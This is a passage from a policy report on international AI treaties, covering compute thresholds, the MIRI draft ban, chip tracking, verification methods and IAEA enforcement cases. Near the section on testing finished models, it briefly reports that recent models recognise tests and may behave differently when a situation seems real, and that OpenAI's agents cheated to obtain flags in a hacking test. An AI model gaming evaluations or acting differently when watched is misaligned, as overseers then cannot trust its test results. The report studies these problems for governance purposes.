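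They let the institutes choose the threshold, and the other proposals they review differ widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26. The highest of these is 100,000 times the lowest.

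Part of the disagreement is about what a compute threshold is for. Belfield wants his to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest training runs at any given time. Most of the treaty proposals would lower theirs as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. A rising threshold is enough if the main danger is a new ability that appears first in the biggest models, but the threshold has to fall if the danger is that more people will become able to build what only the leaders can build today.

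Researchers also disagree about who must prove what. Luca Righetti notes that a model that passes a test of dangerous abilities isn't necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. He would therefore design tests that could persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial in which untrained people attempt the task with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to prove that the model is safe, as other hazardous industries must, though they admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The conditional treaty is closer to their view. With today's tests, an institute that applied the treaty strictly would block almost every frontier model, while one that applied it loosely would rely heavily on the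 developer's word.

### Halting the largest training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, regardless of test results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, and they believe nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and could use only training techniques on an approved list. Companies could keep running their existing models but could train them further by no more than 10^23 FLOP.

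These limits are well below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is not something an inspector can measure. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build one. Scher and colleagues chose the limit on hardware to match. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a declared site within 120 days. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations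 a second:

| Size of training run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | About a week |
| 10^24 FLOP | About two years |
| 10^26 FLOP | About two centuries |

Chips outside the monitored sites would be of little use for a banned training run unless someone secretly linked many small groups of them or found a much more efficient way to train.

The draft also bans some research to guard against more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match one of today's 10^24 FLOP runs in a little over four years. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and governments would track these people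 through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This looks like the weakest part of the plan. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that may have employed 60,000 people, and AI research could be easier to hide because it doesn't need equipment such as fermenters.

A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the regime. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The council could admit other members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does with the IAEA. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this doesn't exist, and propose to begin with confidence-building and transparency.

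Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, also argued for a ban in Persuasion in June 2026. He said the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Members would stop their own developers from building it and use sanctions or export controls against outsiders who tried. He thinks this is enforceable for now because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. He repeated the call in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which TIME published on the day Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council.

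Some people think a deal to ban superintelligence is impossible. Miotti replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because four more countries either acquired nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature or kept them outside it. The world has survived that partly because their leaders control the weapons and fear retaliation. If, as Miotti argues, nobody would control a superintelligence, a ban on it would have to work every time, which the nuclear regime has not done.

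### A shared laboratory

Some proposals would let a single international laboratory build AI models that everyone else is banned from building. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium for all models above 10^24 FLOP. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The campaigner Tolga Bilge proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The earliest precedent for these plans is the Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946.

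A joint laboratory would end the race, at least among its members, and sharing the results would give them a reason to join. It might also attract the technical staff that an inspectorate would struggle to hire. But it would put the most capable models in one place, under one management, where a mistake would be as dangerous as anywhere else. Scholefield and colleagues refuse to exempt such a laboratory from their treaty. In a 2026 article, Miotti calls only for prohibition and does not mention a joint laboratory.

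A joint international laboratory for frontier AI is often called a "CERN for AI". Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because particle physics has few military uses and rivals can share an accelerator with little risk. He considers a joint American and Chinese laboratory neither feasible nor desirable. He would prefer the United States, its allies and the big companies to build frontier models together, in a project modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, though he concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks this option against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and the one for peacefulness depends on China believing the alliance's assurances.

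The table sets the designs side by side.

| Design | Main rule | Who joins, and why | Who inspects | Who decides | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National regulation must meet a common standard | Any state, to keep its trade in AI | The agency, which audits governments | The agency certifies and states restrict trade | ICAO, Financial Action Task Force |
| Belfield | Frontier projects must meet safety standards | American allies first, for access to chips | National regulators, later the agency | Governments and the agency | IAEA, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
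| Scholefield and colleagues | Development pauses if the risk is unacceptable | The United States, China and others, for safety, trade and shared benefits | National institutes and private auditors | Institutes judge and governments enforce | Audits in nuclear power and other hazardous industries |
| Scher and colleagues | No new training above 10^24 FLOP | The United States and China first, to prevent extinction; others also for supervised use of chips | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | A council with vetoes | Non-Proliferation Treaty, START I, Chemical Weapons Convention |
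| Joint laboratory | Only the laboratory may train above a limit | Member states, for a share of the results | Depends on the plan | The laboratory's members | Atomic Development Authority, CERN |
| Miotti in Persuasion | No superintelligence | States that fear losing control of it | Members check each other | Each government at home, members together against outsiders | Nuclear non-proliferation |

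### One training run under three designs

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, so assume each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. The run would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days.

In the mature form of Belfield's scheme, a company notifies its government before a training run and submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. The regulator may have to approve the run. The company must also show that it can protect the model's weights from theft. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop organised cybercriminals. During the run, the data centre sends usage reports to auditors, who can compare them with what the company declared. Independent testers then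 examine the model, and the regulator can delay its release.

The American government keeps its rules in line with the agency's standards and eventually lets the agency's auditors into the data centre. If it refuses, the other members are supposed to cut off its supply of chips. That threat is weak against the United States, whose firms design most of the chips, though production still depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the company would need a national licence but might never deal with the international body.

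The conditional treaty would almost certainly also apply to the run, because 10^26 is at or above every threshold in the review. The company would give the American institute deep access to the model at agreed intervals, which could include access to the weights and permission to retrain it. Accredited private firms would check the company's security and its attitude to safety, and any cloud provider would report how much compute the company had used. If the model proved able on day 60 to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the government would have to halt the project, with two-thirds of the compute already used.

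That decision would rest on an American institute's judgement of an American model, since foreign testers may not get the necessary clearance. China would have to trust the institute when it reported no problem, and Washington would have to halt its own company while Chinese rivals continued. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that site inspections by an international body could reduce suspicion. A treaty that required every large model to be tested for dangerous abilities would also add risk, because it would lead to many more such tests, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in one.

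The MIRI draft would forbid a company from carrying out a training run 100 times the limit. The company could request an exemption, which the draft allows for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto it. For a run of 10^24 operations, the company would have to show inspectors its code and data and wait for both countries to sign off. Its government would already have listed the company's chips in an international register, which the government updates every 90 days. If the government learned of an illegal run, it would have to stop the run and report it.

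The same 32,000 chips would reach the 10^24 limit in about 22 hours. Inspectors who came once a month could miss a run ten times over the limit, so the draft gives them continuing access to the chips. A run of the full 10^26 would take long enough for other governments to notice and respond if monitoring were in place.

### Objections to a single agency

Many researchers doubt that one powerful agency is the right goal. Negotiation is slow, and the IAEA got its model agreement for full inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. If compute requirements fall to a third each year, a threshold that took five years to negotiate would be about 240 times too high on the day it took effect. Some of the drafts try to deal with this. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva, and the MIRI draft lets the head of the technical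 body tighten a limit at once for 30 days while the council decides. These provisions would speed up changes to an existing treaty but would not help governments reach one.

Others would therefore do without a central agency for now. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals by Klein and Patrick and by Roberts and others to strengthen the existing mixture of summits, standards bodies and national institutes, with different countries joining different parts, as in climate policy. Maas and Villalobos fear that separate treaties would leave the rules fragmented, and prefer a framework convention, which sets general aims first and adds detailed protocols later. The record of the UN's framework convention on climate change is discouraging. It took effect in 1994, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005, and then without the United States.

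An agency might also come to serve the companies it inspects. The companies have most of the experts and computers, and some argue that they can test their own models best. Five of the eleven people who wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. This shows how hard it would be to staff an agency with people who had no ties to the industry, though it doesn't make the paper biased. The conditional treaty spreads the work over several public institutes and accredited private auditors, which should make it harder for a company to win over all of them, but this protection is limited if only the home country's institute may look inside a model.

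A more powerful agency can do more harm if it is misused. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in known locations and tracks researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built and controlled a superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unmatched power. This argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would see a large surveillance system built to prevent a distant threat.

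Poorer countries have a different complaint, that they would have to obey rules made by others. The MIRI council would start with two members, who would decide whether to admit more. Belfield concedes that his chip agreement could attract a criticism often made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it allows some countries to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to the rest. Supporters offer shared benefits in return, and Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes for countries that can't afford their own. Ho and colleagues question whether access to models would achieve much in places that lack the education and infrastructure to use them.

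Giving different jobs to different bodies would answer part of this objection. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue can include every country because they have no power over laboratories. Inspection needs consent from the few governments with frontier laboratories, and giving every other country a vote would probably make that consent harder to get.

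## How compliance with AI rules could be checked

A national institute or international agency checking compliance with an AI agreement may have to establish how many AI chips exist and where they are, what those chips are running, how much compute a training run used, and what the finished model can do. Supply-chain records and satellite images already help to count and locate chips, but nobody has a dependable method for establishing what a model can do.

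Baker and his colleagues divide the task in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and they point out that a cheat needs only one gap. If inspectors would catch 95% of false training records but only 20% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat would hide a data centre and face about a 20% chance of being caught. Catching 99% of false records instead of 95% would not raise that chance.

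### Counting the chips and finding them

New chips are fairly easy to follow because production depends on so few companies. Besides making most AI chips, TSMC dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, would have inspectors follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They think this would be technically sufficient today, because governments could halt production altogether if the tracking failed. (They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which is where a plan to close TSMC's factories would run into trouble.)

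Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million have Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may also not know where it is. The buildings that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only about 15% of the total, although it was looking just for large sites.

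An agreement would therefore start by requiring owners to declare their chips, perhaps in a confidential inventory of the kind Krawec describes. If tracking new chips then worked, nobody could add to a secret stock, so finding hidden chips would take one large search at the start.

Export controls on AI chips offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for, and rates each method for cost and intrusiveness. Inspecting a data centre by video is relatively established, has a medium cost and is intrusive mainly during setup. Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business is cheap and not intrusive, but will probably catch only careless buyers. Auditing how much computing power each customer gets from a cloud company would be new. These checks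 would not cover the chips that American companies keep at home or those that China makes for itself, and an agreement between the two countries would depend on verifying those chips.

Satellites can help find large data centres because their chips give off so much heat. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how the evidence weakens as data centres get smaller.

| Chips (Nvidia H100 or equivalent) | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
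|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something the size of a 12-metre container |

Cooling towers on a small building are suspicious because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have one. The limit of about 10 MW comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the study also assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

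Electricity records have a similar limit because other facilities can have the same pattern of use as data centres. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines. At 10 MW, an analyst has to consider perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus these other facilities. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary customers use about as much power.

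A computing cluster could also be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) begins by noting that nobody had seriously investigated whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal one. Baker and colleagues partly address this concern by pointing out that few companies know how to build underwater data centers, and any of their staff might disclose the project.

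### Random checks on a million chips

Take a country that has declared a million chips and a company that secretly uses some of them for a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations. Such a run needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 3.2% of the total. Inspectors pick chips at random and can tell conclusively what each one is doing. A single check misses the forbidden run with a probability of 0.968, so k checks all miss it with a probability of 0.968^k. For a 95% chance of finding it,

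k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.968) ≈ 92.1

and the inspectors need 93 checks. (The formula that the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium gives practically the same number.) That is fewer than one chip in 10,000, so the sheer number of chips is not what makes verification difficult.

The calculation assumes that the inspector arrives while the run is under way. If a check shows only what a chip is doing at that moment, inspectors working over a full year need about 380 checks, because the run occupies the chips for only a quarter of the year. A log that nobody could alter unnoticed would solve this, since an inspector could read it months later.

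Inconclusive checks do more damage. Suppose a check detects forbidden training only one time in ten. Inspectors who arrive during the run would then need about 935 checks. If the check also raises a false alarm on 1% of chips doing permitted work, they will get about three true alarms and nine false ones. The company will say in all twelve cases that it was doing something else, and the inspectors will have to demand more access or drop the matter.

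Checks on the declared million chips, however many, will not find a run on chips that are missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million or so chips might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for about thirty such runs at once, if the chips were of the same quality and somebody could bring them together.

### What a data centre is running

To make a check conclusive, inspectors have to learn what a chip is doing without learning the model's weights. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification for this. Each layer is a set of methods that could verify compliance by itself if it worked fully, so a cheat would have to defeat all the layers in use.

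| Layer | What it would give inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Nobody can yet reliably confirm a whole program from them |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings, from which to estimate the work done | Wide margins of error |
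| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the host's help | Third countries can't easily check it |

The last three layers need no new technology and could start first. The other three need a good deal.

Chips already have some of the features needed to check compliance. One is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. Another is Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. An inspector could use it to test a secret model and receive only a pass or a fail, much like the information barriers designed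 for warheads. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The security record of these features is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. A government intent on cheating would have far more money. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might also distrust the company that designed the other's chips. Inspectors could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare the circuits with the published design, but this is slow and expensive.

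Engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips, a figure that reflects Nvidia's 2023 sales, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion.

Devices outside the chips avoid part of this problem because both sides can inspect the design and agree on a manufacturer. One such device, a network tap, copies a sample of the traffic between chips or servers. It can't copy all of it, because the full traffic at one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most proprietary hardware in the machine to install them. No one has yet solved the problem of telling from the samples whether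 a cluster ran only the declared program.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the tap to the connection between the cluster and the outside world, which is a single point to monitor. This looks easier than installing thousands of taps inside the cluster. However, the tap supplies only raw evidence, which someone still has to analyse, and it does not help with undeclared data centres.

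Sensors would be simpler to build, but the most precise version needs one for each chip. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so inspectors would need millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Baker and colleagues propose building prototypes and trying them with willing companies, then having expert attackers try to defeat them, and only then manufacturing the devices in quantity. They found that the first step had little funding. Donors granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices, enough to buy about 140 of the chips at $30,000 each, and announced between $2 million and $10 million for related work in 2025.

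*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, relies less on new inventions. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as covering satellite images, power monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, a register of chip locations and financial intelligence, but not network taps or the recomputing of training records. Governments could start using many of these methods sooner, but they would learn more about where chips are than about what the chips are doing.

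The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, recommends a gradual approach that begins with tracking compute and moves on to features in the hardware. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the Board's brief, lists what the Board considers potentially verifiable in the near term: the amount and use of compute, the location of data centres, the origin of training data, and whether developers follow safety protocols. The Board seems too optimistic about training data, because inspectors would have to trust the public dataset or supplier that a developer named, and some of the data may come from other AI models.

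### How large a training run was

A developer's own records allow a direct calculation. For the most common kind of model, training takes about six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations

As with nuclear material, the inspector then has to find out whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

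Inspectors could check correctness by recomputing parts of the training, an idea that Yonadav Shavit applied to AI agreements in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a language model.) The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, together with the data and code. Inspectors later choose some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random. For each pair, they repeat the training from the earlier snapshot and check whether the result is very close to the later one.

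Repeating parts of a training run is a practical way to catch large falsifications in the developer's record, but catching small ones takes much more computing. Suppose the developer of the model above saved enough snapshots to divide the run into 1,000 stretches. Repeating one stretch takes 10^23 operations, or about three days on 1,000 chips. If the developer had invented a fifth of the record, inspectors who repeated 14 stretches would have a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch, and the work would take about 40 days. If only a twentieth were false, they would need to repeat 59 stretches for the same chance, which would take nearly six months.

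A matching result shows that the record is consistent, but it doesn't prove that the run took place, because a dishonest developer might be able to construct a consistent record some other way. As defences, researchers have proposed making the developer start from random weights and take the data in a random order, neither of which it could choose, and having inspectors test whether each snapshot has memorised the data it had just seen. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that few experiments have tested them. Random order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own practice material as it goes. Even honest repetitions can differ slightly, because large numbers of chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, so someone has to decide how large a difference to accept.

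Inspectors need the weights, data and code for these checks, and few developers would hand them over. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a small, jointly guarded cluster. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the developer's side would control the doors and cables and limit what information left the room.

Completeness is a question of accounting. An inspector compares the computing a company had available with the computing that its declared work would have used:

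chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a company with 32,000 chips declares a single run of 6 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. The chips were on for a total of about 69 million hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and utilisation was 40%, the declared run accounts for about 42 million of those hours. The other 27 million would have been enough for a second, secret run of about 4 × 10^25 operations. But the company may say that its engineers used the chips inefficiently and reached a utilisation of only 24%. If so, the declared run took all 69 million hours and there was no second run. Utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the hardware, so the claim could be true. Power readings can help to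 check it, though the relation between a chip's power use and its useful work is complicated.

These errors add up as they do in a large plutonium plant. A million chips working at 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in a year. If the inspectors' estimate is uncertain by 10%, it could miss twelve runs of 10^26 operations. They would need to get the error below 0.8% to notice a single run. Baker and colleagues accept that devices outside the chips suit agreements in which a small share of unexplained computing does no great harm.

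### What a finished model can do

Even if inspectors knew everything about a model's training, they would have to test it to find out whether it can help someone make a weapon. It is easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

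Even this modest conclusion assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but recent models can recognise tests. Rost distinguishes this problem from ordinary secrecy. When a company hides how a sentencing tool works, a court can order it to disclose the method, which anyone with statistical training can then judge. But an inspector with full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs still wouldn't know how the model would act when it takes a situation to be real. Rost's broader theory rests on his own ratings of six cases, which he offers as hypotheses, but inspectors would face this difficulty whether or not the theory holds.

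Scores can also be too high. In the July hacking test, OpenAI's agents got some of their flags by cheating, so anyone who looked only at the results would have credited them with exploits they had not carried out.

Looking inside the model would be the obvious remedy but, like Fujimoto and Benz, the UN board considers the techniques too immature for verification.

Inspectors must also check that the company deploys the model they tested and not a different version. The signed certificates from the chips could help by linking a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. Confirming the version is a narrower problem than measuring what a model can do, and hardware might solve it.

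Test results can also go out of date. After the main training run, developers train a model further for particular tasks, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or give it more time to work on each problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with compute thresholds, two of which cover later training: the MIRI draft and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others. *A Narrow Path* would require a new licence for any change that makes a model more capable. A licensing rule based on capability has the right target, but inspectors would again have to rely on tests to apply it. Better tools and longer thinking time don't require further training, so a limit on training compute doesn't cover them.

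### A threshold after two years

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute have a worrying ability. Suppose also that better algorithms then cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of three to six each year. Scher and colleagues cite the lower rate for their draft treaty. The table applies both rates to the earlier example.

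| Time and rate of progress | Operations for the same ability | Chips for 90 days | Power | Conclusive checks among a million declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 93 |
| One year, threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW | 280 |
| One year, sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 7.5 MW | 560 |
| Two years, threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW | 840 |
| Two years, sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.2 MW | 3,400 |

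After two years, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would be between 9 and 36 times too high. The government could lower it, and the number of random checks would still be manageable if the chips were on the list. But finding undeclared chips would become much harder. The training run would fall below the 10 MW limit for satellite detection within a year at the faster rate, and within two at the slower rate. Chips also get faster, which would shrink the site further. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden chips will fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does, because those two methods deal with chips already known to exist.

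The figures that campaigners propose have not always fallen as algorithms improved. Miotti and Wasil suggested 10^21 operations in 2023, whereas *A Narrow Path* would require licences above 10^25 and forbid training above 10^27. Political judgement evidently matters at least as much as measurement in choosing a number.

Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models closely, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others have those abilities. They don't expect it to keep any ability out of reach permanently. Rules on chip production, and perhaps on costly experiments with algorithms, could give governments more time. How much time they need depends on the danger. A company can repair a known software flaw in days, but a country needs years to protect its population against a new pathogen.

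Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads published ones can avoid a threshold altogether, because they skip the training run that inspectors were watching for and can train the model further at a fraction of the original cost. Most of the six layers would miss such small-scale work, but Baker and colleagues suggest that chips or network taps could keep a model's weights encrypted and readable only by approved chips. That protection would last only until someone obtained an unencrypted copy.

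## What happens after a violation is found

An inspector who found a hidden data centre would have no power to close it. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors cannot close the sites they inspect either. They report what they find, and governments decide what to do.

### From a report to a penalty

IAEA inspectors report through the agency's Director General to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's wider membership elects the other 22 for two years. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can stop the agency's technical help and report the country to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Council's options, which range from trade restrictions, travel bans and asset freezes to military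 action. Each government has to put any sanctions into effect at home.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. So a violator on good terms with one of these five may escape UN penalties even if nobody disputes the facts.

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea let inspectors in from 1992 and declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. The IAEA's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times over several years. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and the Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

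The United States negotiated instead. Under an October 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. As Rost points out, any member may leave on 90 days' notice. North Korea claimed it needed only one more day, because it had suspended its 1993 notice on the 89th day. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the first UN sanctions for its nuclear programme followed five days later.

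The inspectors did well in this case to catch a false declaration about less than 100 grams of material, but the freeze that followed came from a bargain rather than a penalty.

Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007, before inspectors had visited the site. The following April, the United States released intelligence indicating that the building had been a nearly finished reactor. Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors arrived, but they still found uranium particles there. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

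Syria's chemical weapons brought a stronger response, at least at first. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it went on using chemical weapons. Russia protected it in the Security Council and in 2017 vetoed the renewal of the team that identified who was behind chemical attacks. The members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, then authorised its staff to name those responsible. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's rights and privileges in the organisation. That was probably a minor loss to a government fighting for its survival. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

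Russia has faced even fewer consequences than Syria. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council when it stood for re-election, though it remained a member of the organisation. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW called the evidence against Russia "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection. Unlike Syria, Russia has not had to answer findings by international investigators, only an accusation by a rival.

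### Iran

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and sanctions began that December. Over eight years later, Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in return for an end to most sanctions, in a deal that took effect in January 2016.

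The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, arguing that it did too little to restrict Iran. IAEA reports at the time showed that Iran was still keeping to the deal's limits. The United States restored its own sanctions, and as they tightened, Iran began to exceed the limits. Accurate reports did not keep the United States in the deal, and a country that is penalized while it complies has little reason to keep complying.

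The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto, known as "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

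On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The finding may not have led to the attacks, but the timing made it easy for Iran to treat the agency as a party to the conflict.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides later tried to restore it. According to a chronology in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian site Tabnak, they agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

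On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia and China were among the three opponents, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any penalty.

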